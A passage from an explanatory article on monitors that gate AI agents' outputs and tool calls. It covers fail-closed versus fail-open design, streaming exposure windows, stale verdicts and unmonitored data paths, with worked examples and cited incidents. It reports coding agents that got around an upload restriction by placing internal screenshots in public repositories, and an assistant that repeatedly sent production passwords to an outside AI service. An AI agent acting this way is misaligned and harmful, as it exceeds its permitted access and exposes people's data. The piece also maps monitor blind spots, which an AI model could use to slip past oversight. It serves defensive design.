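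In their simulation, the robot recovered successfully in 93% of cases with all components in place, but in only 31% without the component that plans the recovery. These were simulated faults on one type of robot arm, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a fail-closed system also needs a plan for what to do after it stops.

For ordinary actions, Chepuri and Srivastava's monitor fails closed on almost any defect, including an expired mission, a missing field, out-of-date information about the robot, and an exception in the checking code. A separate policy may authorise a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping, releasing dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position, or asking a person for help. Each would have narrow conditions on when the robot may use it.

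This is still consistent with failing closed, because people checked the robot's emergency action in advance, when they had time to think about it. But the conditions on that action matter a great deal. Returning to base is a likely choice for an emergency list, and the monitor wrongly allowed it when the low-battery condition was missing.

The emergency set is only a design proposal. In 240 attack trials, two language models produced 109 unauthorised actions, and the monitor rejected all of them. In a separate test, it accepted all seven legitimate actions. None of these experiments crashed the monitor to check whether the emergency actions stayed available and everything else stopped.

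The support agent could have something similar. A fixed message saying that a person will reply soon contains no customer data, so the harness can send it without a verdict.

### Deciding without a verdict

The harness can't tell whether a particular draft is harmful, but it isn't completely ignorant either. The company may know roughly how many drafts contain a stray account number. Let b be that share, L the cost of exposing one number, and D the cost of delaying one harmless reply. On average, sending an unchecked draft costs b × L, and holding it costs (1 − b) × D. Holding is cheaper when

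L / D > (1 − b) / b

For the support agent, b is 2%, so the right-hand side is 49. The company should hold unchecked drafts if exposing one account number is worse than delaying 49 harmless replies. That is probably true, since each exposure means an investigation and a letter to a customer. If the monitor mostly times out on long drafts and 10% of those contain an account number, the threshold drops to 9. If only one draft in a thousand contained an account number, the threshold would be 999, and failing open could be reasonable for data that aren't very sensitive.

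Not knowing what is in the draft is therefore a reason to hold it only if an exposure is much worse than a delay. The calculation also sets the harm from a delay at a fixed amount, which is wrong for the stolen card and the robot arm.

A monitor can also allow an action because information is missing, without giving the harness an error to handle. Suppose a rule forbids emails to addresses outside the company, and the lookup that checks whether an address is external fails. If the code records the failed lookup as "false", the monitor treats the address as internal and allows the email.

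LeanGuard, the monitor that Sankar and colleagues tested, prevents this by keeping errors separate from the answer "false". It allows a tool call only if four conditions hold:

- at least one rule permits the call
- the call meets every requirement that applies to it
- no prohibition applies
- no relevant rule produced an error

In the email example, the prohibition wouldn't apply, but the call would fail the last condition because of the lookup error, so LeanGuard would refuse it. The researchers proved mathematically that the decision procedure follows this definition. The proof doesn't establish that the rules or the information reaching the monitor are correct.

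### What failing closed cost in LeanGuard's tests

Sankar and colleagues also measured how much ordinary work their monitor stopped. They ran five open Qwen models with and without LeanGuard on DTap, a benchmark that mixes legitimate tasks with attacks in simulated business applications. The agent was allowed to read the customer's own records and public data, but not to change anything.

LeanGuard reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but it also reduced the share of legitimate tasks that the agents completed from 53.1% to 12.5%. That loss looks severe, and anyone who attributed it to failing closed would probably never use a fail-closed monitor.

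The reasons for the refusals tell a different story. Outside the medical tasks, LeanGuard stopped 15,291 calls during legitimate work. Some calls count under more than one reason:

| Why LeanGuard stopped the call | Calls | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No authority or approval for the action | 9,431 | 61.7% |
| Call did not fit the tool's interface | 3,684 | 24.1% |
| Monitor could not determine what the call would do | 2,310 | 15.1% |
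| Call did not fit the current state, such as a missing record | 1,994 | 13.0% |
| A required earlier step was missing | 1,933 | 12.6% |
| Policy prohibited the action | 347 | 2.3% |
| Fault in the connecting code or infrastructure | 77 | 0.5% |

In most of these refusals, the monitor was working and applied a policy that gave the agent no permission to make changes. Only 77 calls failed because something around the monitor broke.

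The 2,310 calls that LeanGuard couldn't interpret are closer to cases with a missing verdict. Across all the tests, nearly half of the calls it couldn't interpret were general shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Others were stock trades without a stated price. A fail-open monitor would have let all of them through, although nobody could say in advance what they would do.

The researchers also traced 1,918 legitimate tasks that the agents completed without LeanGuard but failed with it. In 992 tasks, LeanGuard first blocked the agent from registering a patient, and in 810 it first blocked some other change for lack of permission. The first block came from a fail-closed check in only 103 tasks, about 5%, for example because of an error or a call the monitor couldn't interpret. LeanGuard never intervened in the other 13, so the difference was due to chance.

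Narrow permissions therefore caused most of the drop in task success in these tests, and failing closed caused little of it. Success on the telecom tasks, which rarely needed to change anything, was 75.1% without LeanGuard and 75.3% with it, which supports this reading. The count may somewhat understate the effect of failing closed, since a task that first failed for lack of permission might have hit an error later. The infrastructure also seldom failed, so the results can't show what happens when a monitor is down for an afternoon.

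The same team also tested LeanGuard on τ²-bench, with rules that let the agent make changes under conditions such as the customer's confirmation. Task success was 72.7% without a monitor and 68.9% when LeanGuard refused calls without explanation. When it included the failed rule in the refusal, success was 70.9%, which is not significantly different from the result without a monitor. Of the 1,702 calls that LeanGuard stopped, 72 were stopped because of faults in the connecting code, all involving the precision of a price. A small bug in supporting code can therefore cause a monitor to block legitimate work repeatedly, even if its rules are right.

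### The Cloudflare outage

Failing closed does much more harm when a monitor handles everyone's traffic. Cloudflare, which carries and filters web traffic for many sites, reported that its network began to fail at 11:20 UTC on 18 November 2025, after a change to a database's permissions (Cloudflare, 2025). The change made the database write duplicate entries into a file for Bot Management, the service that estimates whether a request comes from an automated program. The file doubled in size.

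According to the company's account, quoted by Willison (2025), Cloudflare's systems then sent the larger file to every machine in the network. The file exceeded the size limit of the software on those machines, and loading it caused an unhandled error that crashed the software. Visitors to customers' sites received error pages. ThousandEyes (2025), a network-monitoring company, saw the failures from outside and traced them to the moment when the bot service tried to evaluate a request.

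According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the disruption lasted about two hours and ten minutes. On 5 December, a second failure affected 28% of the applications behind the network for about 25 minutes.

An unhandled exception had made the filter fail closed by accident. The older version of the software kept running but gave every request a bot score of 0, according to stas-in-ops (2025), a personal blog that summarised the company's account. Each customer's own rules would then have determined whether those requests got through.

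After the December failure, Cloudflare promised to replace what it called "incorrectly applied hard-fail logic" in its critical traffic systems. If a configuration file is corrupt, the software should log the error and either return to a known good state or pass traffic without scoring it. Cloudflare also said some services would probably let customers choose between failing open and failing closed. In May 2026, Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) announced that the repair programme was complete and said the work would have avoided both outages. The third-party reference site sysdesign-wiki quotes the company's new preference for using the last known good configuration, or "fail stale".

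Cloudflare's choice makes sense for a bot filter. Most unscored requests come from ordinary visitors, and one unwanted visit from a bot is rarely serious. Refusing everything would also block the people the filter is meant to protect (sysdesign-wiki). The support agent's drafts are different because a single one can permanently expose someone's account number, so the outage isn't evidence that monitors should fail open in general.

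Failing stale is more widely useful. If a monitor can't load today's policy, it can apply yesterday's and still give a real verdict on each new draft. But this doesn't help when the monitor times out, because the harness can't reuse an earlier draft's verdict for a new one.

### Outages, overload and the off switch

A fail-closed harness stops whenever any monitor it requires is down. Suppose the support agent needs verdicts from three monitors, each of which works 99.9% of the time, and their failures are independent:

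0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 ≈ 0.997

At least one monitor is then unavailable about 0.3% of the time, or 2.2 hours in a 730-hour month, compared with about 44 minutes for a single monitor. At a steady 10,000 drafts a day, the harness would hold about 900 drafts a month, and about 18 of them would contain another customer's account number.

If all three monitors run on the same server and always fail together, the total is still only 44 minutes. A spare copy of each monitor can reduce the downtime if the copies fail separately. Cloudflare had a network of machines, but they all received the same faulty file.

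Failing closed also lets anyone who can overload a monitor stop the service. For the support agent, that might be a customer who sends a huge number of messages, maliciously or not. Chepuri and Srivastava say that their proofs don't cover denial of service against their monitor. Failing open wouldn't remove this weakness, because an overload would then switch off the check instead of the service. If the data are sensitive, stopping the service is better, but the company still has to prevent overloads.

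A harder problem is that people may switch the monitor off after repeated refusals. Saltzer and Schroeder anticipated something like this in another principle, psychological acceptability, which holds that protection should be easy enough to use that people apply it routinely. After the Cloudflare outage, Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for affected companies, including whether staff had moved work to personal devices or unapproved services, and whether temporary workarounds had become permanent. These questions are sensible, but they don't show how often people do these things.

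If the support agent's monitor fails at random on 0.5% of drafts, failing closed prevents about one exposure a day. Switching the monitor off for a day exposes 200 account numbers instead of about 10. Those roughly 190 extra exposures are more than failing closed would prevent in six months. If the monitor mostly times out on long drafts, failing closed prevents five exposures a day and would take 38 days to prevent that many.

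So a company that wants to fail closed should also make refusals rare and easy to resolve. Otherwise, it may end up with less protection than a fail-open harness would provide.

### Choosing a failure mode for each action

One setting for the whole agent is usually too crude, because the same agent may answer customers, search public pages and freeze bank cards. For each action, the developer can ask four questions:

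- **Reversibility:** Can somebody undo the action, and would they find out in time that they needed to?
- **Sensitivity:** What is the worst data the action could carry to someone unauthorised?
- **Cost of delay:** Who is harmed if the action waits, and how quickly?
- **Degraded mode:** Is there a reduced set of operations that can stay available while the monitor is not working?

For a support agent at a bank, the answers might look like this:

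| Action | Can somebody undo it? | Data at risk | Cost of delay | When there is no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send a reply about an account | No | High | Usually low | Hold the reply and send a fixed acknowledgement |
| Search public help pages with a preset query | Yes | None | Low | Allow |
| Issue a refund | Sometimes | Low | Moderate | Refer to a person |
| Freeze a stolen card | Yes | Low | High | Allow if the customer has passed an identity check |

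The search is safe only because the query is preset. If the agent could write its own query for an outside search engine, the harness should hold the search too, because the query might include an account number. A stranger could also use a card freeze to cut off somebody's money, so ordinary code has to confirm that the identity check passed before the harness allows the freeze.

The most difficult actions are irreversible, sensitive and urgent all at once. A hospital's agent might need to send a patient's allergies to an emergency ward elsewhere. Holding the message could endanger the patient, and sending it unchecked could give the record to the wrong person. The hospital can reduce the problem by authorising a short list of emergency wards in advance and having ordinary code check the address and the patient's identifier. If it can't specify the exception that precisely, it needs to keep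 someone on duty whenever the agent is running to make the decision.

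## When the verdict comes too late

Failing closed doesn't help if the monitor returns "block" half a second after the customer has read someone else's account number. The log still records a successful detection, because the check ran and the verdict was right.

Late verdicts are a particular risk with language models because the models write replies one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, about four characters on average in English. Chat products usually display each token as the model produces it, which engineers call streaming, so that users don't have to wait for the whole reply. The monitor may then flag a reply after part of it has already been displayed.

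### Three ways to release a reply

Suppose the support agent writes a reply of 160 tokens at 80 tokens a second, which takes two seconds, and the monitor needs half a second for each check. The harness can release the reply in three ways:

1. It waits for the whole reply, checks it and then releases it. The customer sees nothing for 2.5 seconds and then gets all the text at once.
2. It collects the text in a buffer and checks it in chunks. With chunks of 40 tokens, the first chunk is complete after half a second, and the monitor clears it half a second later while the model writes the next one. The customer sees the first words after one second and the last ones after 2.5.
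3. It releases each token at once and sends the monitor a copy. This is an asynchronous check. The customer sees the first word almost immediately and the whole reply after two seconds, but a "block" can stop only the tokens that haven't left yet.

Several products use one of the first two by default. LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to many companies' models, withholds the whole response until it has passed one scan, according to LiteLLM's *Bedrock Guardrails*. OpenAI's guardrails library also completes every check before showing any output, as OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* explains. Microsoft's Azure and Amazon's model-hosting service, Bedrock, check streamed text in buffered chunks.

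All four also let the developer choose the third arrangement, asynchronous checking. For the support agent, that choice matters more than most of the faults described so far. If the company switches to it, a monitor that detects 95% of bad drafts still flags 190 of the 200 each day, but nearly all 200 numbers reach customers instead of ten. LiteLLM describes its asynchronous option as "detect-and-log, not prevention".

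The temptation to show a reply before the monitor has checked all of it exists only in live chat, where the customer watches the text appear. If the agent answers by email, the monitor can check the whole reply before it is sent, and the customer won't notice the delay.

### The exposure window

With an asynchronous check, the amount of text that leaves while the monitor is working is easy to estimate:

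tokens released = output speed × checking delay

If an agent streams 80 tokens a second and the monitor's verdict takes half a second, the agent sends 40 tokens, or about 160 characters, before the verdict arrives. A 12-digit account number takes between four and 12 tokens in most models, depending on how they split up digits, so the agent can easily send the whole number in that time.

Measured delays vary widely. *LLM-Redactor* (2026) timed several ways of removing personal data from text before it goes to an outside model. Software that recognises names, email addresses and similar items took 14 to 28 milliseconds, but adding a small language model to rephrase the text raised the total to between 1.7 and 2.5 seconds. *StepGuard* (2026), a language model that checks an agent's tool calls, took about 600 milliseconds per check. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 36 milliseconds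 for a model that checks a reply sentence by sentence.

| Check | Delay | Tokens released at 80 per second |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising names and addresses (*LLM-Redactor*) | 14–28 ms | 1–2 |
| Checking a sentence (Yu and colleagues) | 36 ms | 3 |
| Checking a tool call (*StepGuard*) | 600 ms | 48 |
| Rephrasing with a language model (*LLM-Redactor*) | 1.7–2.5 s | 133–202 |

These teams used different equipment for different jobs, so the table gives only a rough idea of the range.

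A faster monitor doesn't solve the problem for something as short as an account number. A rule that looks for 12 digits can't match until the last digit arrives, and by then the harness has released the other 11. The formula omits those digits because it counts only the text released after the monitor has enough to reach a verdict. If the monitor processes ten tokens at a time, up to nine more may be released while it waits for a full batch. A faster check does cut off a long harmful passage sooner, which is the case vendors of these filters mostly have in mind.

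Microsoft guarantees in *Content streaming* that the signal from Azure's asynchronous filter will arrive within about 1,000 characters of the offending text. That is roughly 250 tokens, or three seconds of output at 80 tokens a second. The support agent's 160-token reply is only about 640 characters long, so the customer could receive all of it before the guarantee requires a signal.

In an example from Microsoft's documentation, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude". The stream ends with a message covering characters 65 to 1,056. Such messages refer only to text the service has already sent, so it seems to have sent about 990 characters before the filter stopped the rest.

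Microsoft used to restrict who could use this mode. When Microsoft (2023) announced it, customers had to apply, and the company described it as a feature for "approved, trusted customers". In October 2024 it was still a preview, open only to customers approved to modify their filters. Now any customer can turn it on. The wording of the warning that users may see harmful text first has barely changed, so customers now have to judge a risk that Microsoft used to judge for them.

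This matters more for data protection than it used to, because Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* now lists a filter for personally identifiable information in the model's output. Microsoft says both streaming modes support optional filters, so a company could apparently run this filter asynchronously. The filter would then flag a phone number after the customer had already seen it.

Bedrock's guardrails can mask sensitive information, but according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, they don't support masking in asynchronous mode. This makes sense, since masking has to replace the number before anyone receives it. In asynchronous mode, Bedrock blocks the chunks that come after it has identified a problem, so the support agent's customer would receive the account number but not the closing line.

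### Checking in chunks

Buffering output in chunks avoids the exposure window because the harness releases only text that the monitor has cleared. In Azure, this still depends on the filter running at all. The main design question is how large the chunks should be.

The product of output speed and checking delay is also the smallest chunk size at which a monitor that checks one chunk at a time can keep up. For the half-second monitor, that is 40 tokens. With ten-token chunks, a new chunk would arrive every eighth of a second and the 16 checks would take eight seconds in all, so the customer would get the reply much later than if the harness had checked it once at the end.

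Yu and colleagues' system works with small chunks because its checks are fast. The model keeps writing into a hidden buffer while the monitor checks the previous sentence, and the customer sees only sentences that have passed. In a simulation of replies averaging 160 tokens in 16 chunks, pausing the model for every check added 576 milliseconds of delay. Letting it continue added only 36 milliseconds at speeds up to 160 tokens a second, the same as a single check at the end. At 320 tokens a second, the model finished chunks slightly faster than the monitor could check them, and the delay rose to 102.5 milliseconds.

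The simulation used a fixed delay for each check, so it doesn't account for slow networks or busy monitors, but it still weakens the case for asynchronous checking considerably. At 80 tokens a second, a customer would see the first checked chunk after about 0.16 seconds. Releasing the text unchecked would save about 0.15 seconds, which few people would notice.

Checking a reply in chunks creates a new way for the monitor to miss data, because the data can be split between two chunks. Suppose the reply contains the account number 4417 2093 5586 and the first chunk ends after "4417 20". The monitor checks a chunk that ends with six digits, then one that starts with six digits. Neither matches a rule that looks for 12 digits, so the harness releases both chunks and the customer reads the complete number.

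An overlapping buffer fixes this. The number is 14 characters long with its spaces, so the harness holds back the last 13 characters of each chunk and puts them in front of the next one. The monitor checks the joined text, and if it is clean, the harness releases all but the last 13 characters. Any number of that length is therefore checked whole before its first digit is released. At the end of the reply, the harness releases the remaining characters after a final check.

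Holding back 13 characters delays the text by about 0.04 seconds at the agent's speed. The harness must not send these characters until the monitor has checked them together with the next chunk. If it sends them immediately and only includes them again in the next check, the monitor will detect the number after half of it has been sent.

The method needs a maximum length for the protected item. Account numbers have one, but a medical disclosure might consist of a name in the first sentence and a diagnosis in the fifth. To catch such a disclosure, the monitor has to reread everything written so far, as Yu and colleagues' monitor does. It can't retract the name, but blocking the diagnosis will often be enough to prevent the disclosure.

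### Judging unfinished text

A monitor that checks text before it is complete also has to predict how it will continue. A sentence that begins "The other customer's account number is" may continue with the number or with "not something I can share". According to *FreoStream* (2026), streaming monitors block sensitive but harmless replies and do worse against deliberate attacks because they lack the later text.

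Researchers have tried several designs for such monitors. Some judge every token:

- *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) trained a monitor on 29,000 pairs of prompts and responses with labels on individual tokens. The training also used knowledge of the complete response to guide the monitor's judgment of incomplete text.
- The monitor in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) labels each token as safe, unsafe or potentially controversial. The surrounding program decides what to do with the label.
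- *NExT-Guard* (2026) avoids the expense of labelling tokens by tracking signals that already exist inside a trained model.
- *PGuard* (2026) scores the latest token in the same computation that predicts the next one. It can send flagged text to a slower monitor for a closer look, so the slow check doesn't hold up everything else.

Yu and colleagues' monitor checks whole sentences because, they argue, single tokens contain too little meaning for a stable judgment. They compared it with seven others on five sets of test conversations. On average, it flagged 90.5% of unsafe replies within the first two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe ones at some point. On WildGuardTest, one of the five sets, it flagged 88.7% of unsafe replies within two sentences, compared with 52.8% for the streaming version of Qwen3Guard, with similar false-alarm rates of 4.5% and 4.0%.

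The advantage looks real, but the team built one of the five test sets itself, using the same methods as for its training data. On another set, the false-alarm rate was 15.2%. Even the average rate of 7.41% would be a problem for the support agent, because the monitor would wrongly stop about 726 of the agent's 9,800 harmless replies to customers each day.

The tests also mainly cover harmful text, so the 90.5% doesn't estimate how many stray account numbers such a monitor would find. A flag within two sentences can still come too late. If the first sentence contains the number and the monitor flags it only after the second, the harness has already released the first. For fixed-format data, a pattern rule with an overlapping buffer is probably a better first check than any of these classifiers, although it would still need the customer's record to determine whose number it had found.

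### Actions that start before the check ends

An agent can also act while a check is running. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, a library for building agents, checks on the user's input run in parallel with the agent by default. OpenAI's *Guardrails* warns that the agent may already have run tools by the time a check flags the input.

A tool call can expose data if it runs before the input check finishes. Suppose someone asks the support agent to email an account statement to a new address. If the check takes two seconds and the agent calls its email tool after one, the whole statement is sent a second before the verdict. The library then raises an exception, which stops the agent's next step but doesn't recall the email.

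Developers can avoid this by setting `runInParallel` to false, which makes the agent wait for the input check. They can also give the email tool a check that runs before each call. OpenAI recommends putting validation next to the tool that causes the side effect. This protects data better because the check reads the actual recipient and text. It also lets the agent start work that has no outside effect.

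*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) checks an agent's work just before the final reply, to avoid noticeably slowing the agent with a check after each tool call. Its monitor receives a record of the calls but does not block them. The check can therefore protect the reply to the user, but it cannot stop an email the agent sent three steps earlier.

The measurements in *StepGuard* suggest that the delay from checking each call is often bearable. On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents with tools, the agent made an average of 4.22 calls per task. Checking all of them took 2.53 seconds, or 7.24% of the total time. The checks would slow tasks with dozens of quick calls more, but for those a developer could check only the tools that can send data out.

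Some agents go further and call tools before they know whether they need the results. *Speculative Interaction Agents* (2026) describes an agent that does this to save time, then corrects or cancels calls as more information arrives. The harness holds any call that isn't safe to run early, so if the agent cancels that call, it never runs. This prevents unwanted changes, such as a booking that nobody asked for. It does much less to prevent exposure, because a search changes nothing but still reveals to the search company what the agent was looking for.

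*Ghost Tool Calls* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks about the penalty for ending a lease early. The agent searches for tenancy law, and also looks up available apartments and loan rates in case the user asks about them next. It never uses the apartment and loan results, but the companies that received those queries still have a record of the agent's guess that the user may be short of money.

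The researchers wrote 30 tasks, each with a hidden sensitive label, and asked a language model to pick the label from a list after reading what an outside company would have received. With only the necessary calls, it was right 44% of the time. With the speculative calls added, that rose to 97%. The timing of the protection then made nearly all the difference:

| Protection | Labels recovered |
|---|---|
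| None | 97% |
| Cleaning up the record after the agent has chosen its path | 97% |
| Allowing only tools that read data | 97% |
| Rewriting sensitive terms before sending the call | 53% |
| Using an internal substitute for the outside tool | 42% |

Mohammadi and colleagues fixed the necessary calls in advance in this test, so the 97% is probably higher than an ordinary agent would produce. Without protection, the observer recovered 49% of the labels when a language model planned the calls. Rewriting cut that to 4%, and the internal substitute cut it to zero. Late clean-up failed in both versions because, as with a late verdict, the other company already had the data.

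### Verdicts that go stale

A verdict can also come too early. The monitor approves an action, something changes, and the harness carries out an action that the monitor would no longer approve. Computer scientists call this a time-of-check to time-of-use fault.

For example, the support agent asks permission to email the file `statement.pdf` to a customer. The monitor opens the file, finds only that customer's details and allows the email. Before the harness sends the email, another program replaces the file with the next customer's statement under the same name. Permission to read a file can also change in this interval, for instance if an employee loses access to a case between the check and the reply.

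*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) is the first study of this fault in agents that use language models. Using a benchmark of 66 realistic tasks, it tested rewriting the user's prompt, monitoring whether the relevant data had changed, and fusing tools so that less could happen between steps. Together, these reduced the share of agent runs with the fault only from 12% to 8%. Web pages are particularly exposed because they can change at any moment. A survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), cites work that found the same fault in ten open-source browser agents.

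Human approval can make the gap much longer. OpenAI's SDK can pause an agent before a sensitive tool call, store its state and resume when a person has decided. OpenAI presents this as suitable for reviews that take time. By the time the reviewer answers, the file or order named in the stored call may have changed or been replaced.

The harness can reduce the risk by tying a verdict to exactly what the monitor checked. It can make fixed copies of the file and the recipient's address, have the monitor check them, and then send the copied file to the copied address. The harness has to look up permissions again immediately before it acts, because they may have changed since the monitor checked them. Some monitors repeat their checks at that point.

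### When an asynchronous check is enough

The argument for asynchronous checking is that people like fast replies and can tolerate some kinds of mistake. If a writing assistant produces an offensive paragraph, the program can stop after a few lines and delete them from the screen. The user has seen something unpleasant, but deleting the text removes most of the harm. Microsoft suggests the asynchronous mode for internal development tools and creative writing assistants, and advises against it where an application can't remove text after displaying it.

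That defence doesn't work for secrets or irreversible tool calls. Deleting the account number from the chat window doesn't remove it from a screenshot or a notification on the customer's phone, and a program that received the number may have acted on it within milliseconds.

An asynchronous check still has some value in these cases. It can stop a second account number from following the first, and the company can use it to learn that an exposure has happened and whom to notify. It can also supplement a check that blocks. For live chat, the support agent could use a fast rule that scans buffered text and holds back any account number not belonging to the current customer, while a slower language-model judge reviews the conversation in parallel. For email, the harness can wait for both checks before sending.

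## Data the monitor never sees or misjudges

A fail-closed harness gives no protection if the monitor never receives text containing an account number, or if it reads the text and wrongly returns "allow". Nothing crashes or times out in either case, so the harness has no error to handle and the log looks normal.

A company can fix missing coverage by finding the unchecked path and monitoring it, but to fix wrong verdicts it has to improve the monitor or change how readily the monitor blocks.

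### Complete mediation

Saltzer and Schroeder's design principle of complete mediation requires a system to check every access to every protected item. Anderson similarly requires that a reference monitor always be invoked. A single unchecked path violates complete mediation, however good the checks on the other paths are.

The support agent's company may think of its output as the reply that the customer reads, but data can leave in other ways:

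- In tool-call arguments, such as the body of an email or a query to an outside search engine.
- In file uploads, if the agent attaches a spreadsheet of old tickets and the monitor reads only the message around it.
- In images, because a screenshot of an account page shows the number as pixels, which a text monitor can't read.
- In messages between agents, if the support agent passes a case and its whole history to another company's billing agent.
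- In requests to the model provider, because whatever the agent reads becomes part of its next request to the model.
- Through older endpoints, if the company puts a monitor on the new version of its service but leaves the old address working.

Weng and colleagues found similar gaps inside programs, where a check often covered only some of the paths to an action.

An agent can send data to its model provider just by reading a file, which is easy to overlook. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a case that the security company NordLayer found with its own monitoring product. An engineer asked a coding assistant to review some software changes, and the project's instructions pointed the assistant to an access token in a configuration file that also held production passwords. The assistant read the whole file in 10 sessions over three weeks, and each time it sent the contents to an outside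 AI service. A monitor on the assistant's final answers could not have prevented this, because the assistant had already sent the passwords by the time it wrote an answer.

### A fail-closed gateway with an unchecked route

AISIX, a gateway made by the company API7, passes requests from agents to models and tools and can check them on the way. Its guardrails now fail closed by default. But API7's *Guardrail Behavior* warns that no guardrail runs on the gateway's Files routes, which handle uploads and downloads, whatever the failure setting. An account number that a rule would block in a chat message would therefore get through in an uploaded file.

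The gateway's record of a file transfer has empty fields where evidence of a check would normally be, and nothing marks the check as missing. If the company searches its records for failed or bypassed checks, it won't find these transfers.

API7 documents several other limits:

| Path through the gateway | What the guardrails can check |
|---|---|
| Chat | Messages and replies |
| Files | Nothing |
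| Calls to outside tools | Arguments and results, but not if the guardrail covers only a model |
| Messages to another agent | The message but not the reply |
| Image generation | The prompt but not the image |
| Live sessions | Text but not binary data |
| Reasoning that the model writes before its answer | Normally nothing |

Masking can also miss data. On one route, the gateway can mask an account number in the readable summary of a model's earlier reasoning, but it forwards an encrypted copy of that reasoning to the provider unchanged, so the provider still receives the number.

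Coverage can also shrink after a company has tested it. In AISIX, a guardrail on the general entry `openai/*` covers every model reached through that entry. If an administrator later adds a separate entry for one OpenAI model, requests for that model no longer go through the guardrail. Deleting the last link between a guardrail and the traffic it covers switches the guardrail off, and the gateway logs only one warning. After an update, the gateway also stopped scanning model-written reasoning on three routes.

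API7 deserves some credit for documenting its gaps. Other gateways probably have gaps too, and a company can't assume that a product checks a path just because its documentation lists no exception. It would be safer to send a made-up account number down every path, see whether the monitor flags it, and repeat the test after each change.

### Screenshots in public repositories

*PixelLeak*, which the security company Glow published on 29 September 2026, describes a leak of more than 13,000 internal images through public repositories on GitHub, a site where developers store and review code. The images came from developers at over 300 organisations.

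In the cases Glow investigated, a developer had asked a coding agent to show that a visual change worked. The reviewers needed screenshots, but GitHub only allowed image uploads through a web browser, and the agents used the command line. Some agents got around this by putting the images in a public repository, where anyone could see them. At one manufacturer with over 100,000 employees, the screenshots included a utility company's billing records.

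The images were hard for security teams to find. In 93% of cases, they were in a repository under an employee's own username, so a search of the company's GitHub organisation would miss them. Glow also warns against relying on scanners alone because "they read text, not pixels".

A monitor on the agent's final message would have had the same difficulty, since the message might contain only a link. Even the tool call that uploads a screenshot may show just a file name. But a rule against creating public repositories would stop this kind of leak without the monitor having to read the picture.

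Glow's evidence for how the leak happens is stronger than its evidence for the leak's size. In a laboratory test, Glow asked an agent to change the colour of a header in a small game, and the agent created a public repository for the screenshots. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (2026) notes that Glow didn't name the affected organisations. According to Mynavi News' *AIエージェントがスクショ1万3000枚を公開リポジトリにアップロード* (2026), Glow also hasn't explained how it found and counted the images, or said whether outsiders took any. Even if nobody did, the billing records reached a store that wasn't authorised to hold them, so this was an exposure.

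This workaround may become less common. Mynavi News reports that GitHub's command-line tool gained an option for attaching files on 1 September, although the option doesn't work with GitHub Enterprise Server, the version of GitHub that companies run themselves.

### The Microsoft 365 Copilot fault

A monitor can also miss part of a path it generally covers. Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using a worker's emails and documents. Companies can set a data loss prevention policy to stop it from processing items labelled "confidential". In early 2026, Copilot summarised some emails with that label despite such a policy.

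Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes a notice to customers in which Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labelled items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders didn't seem to be affected. Customers reported the problem on 21 January, Microsoft issued the notice on 3 February, and a fix was rolling out by 10 February.

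The fault was probably harder to notice because the policy worked elsewhere. An administrator who tested it with a confidential email in the inbox would have seen Copilot withhold the contents. Office365ITPros points out that Sent Items was an obvious folder to test, since confidential messages regularly end up there.

Copilot received confidential emails that a policy was meant to keep from it, so the bug exposed data to an unauthorised system. ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* quotes a Microsoft spokesperson as saying that nobody gained access to information "they weren't already authorized to see". That is plausible, because the users had written the affected emails themselves. This exposure was much milder than sending a customer's account number to a stranger.

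Microsoft's short description doesn't make clear whether the policy check skipped the two folders or ran on them but had no effect. Either way, a fail-closed setting would have helped only if the fault had produced an error.

### Checking an agent's text or its tool calls

Monitoring tool calls closes one of the gaps listed above, but the monitor also has to judge them correctly. In *RAIL Guard*, Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026) tested how much such checks help. They wrote 400 scenarios in which an agent could use tools for tasks such as sending email, moving money and reading health records, and ran four models through them. One monitor read only the agent's text and stopped its tool calls if the text failed the check. Another read the proposed tool call, its arguments and the surrounding context.

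The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent carried out an unsafe tool call:

| Model | No monitor | Text only | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 8.0% | 7.2% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.3 | 16.8% | 14.0% | 13.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.0% | 2.4% | 6.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.6% | 8.8% | 5.6% |
| Average | 10.6% | 8.1% | 7.7% |

These percentages fit 250 runs per model better than 400, so they probably cover only the scenarios that the annotators had labelled unsafe.

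Checking tool calls worked better than checking text for three of the four models, but checking text worked much better for Claude. The average difference between the two monitors is so small that it could easily be chance (p = 0.744). Verma and colleagues explain that when Claude refuses something in its text, it tends not to make the tool call, so its text is a good guide to what it will do.

A company needs to check an agent's tool calls. For example, a support agent might write "I've emailed your statement" but send the statement to the wrong customer. The sentence is harmless, and only the address in the tool call shows the error.

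More worryingly, neither monitor achieved much. Checking tool calls cut the average from 10.6% to 7.7%, so nearly three-quarters of the unsafe calls still went ahead, even though the monitor could read them. Letting the agent revise its plan after a block brought the figure to 7.1%, which wasn't clearly better. The researchers work for the company that makes RAIL Guard, so they had little reason to make it look weak.

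### False negatives, false positives and thresholds

A monitor produces a false negative when it allows something it should have blocked, and a false positive when it blocks something harmless.

Many monitors give each item a score and block it if the score reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more bad drafts but also blocks more good ones. Suppose the support agent's monitor scores drafts from 0 to 1 and performs like this on 200 bad drafts and 9,800 good ones:

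| Threshold | Bad drafts detected | Good drafts blocked | Account numbers missed per day | Good replies withheld per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 80% | 0.2% | 40 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 95% | 2% | 10 | 196 |
| 0.3 | 98% | 5% | 4 | 490 |

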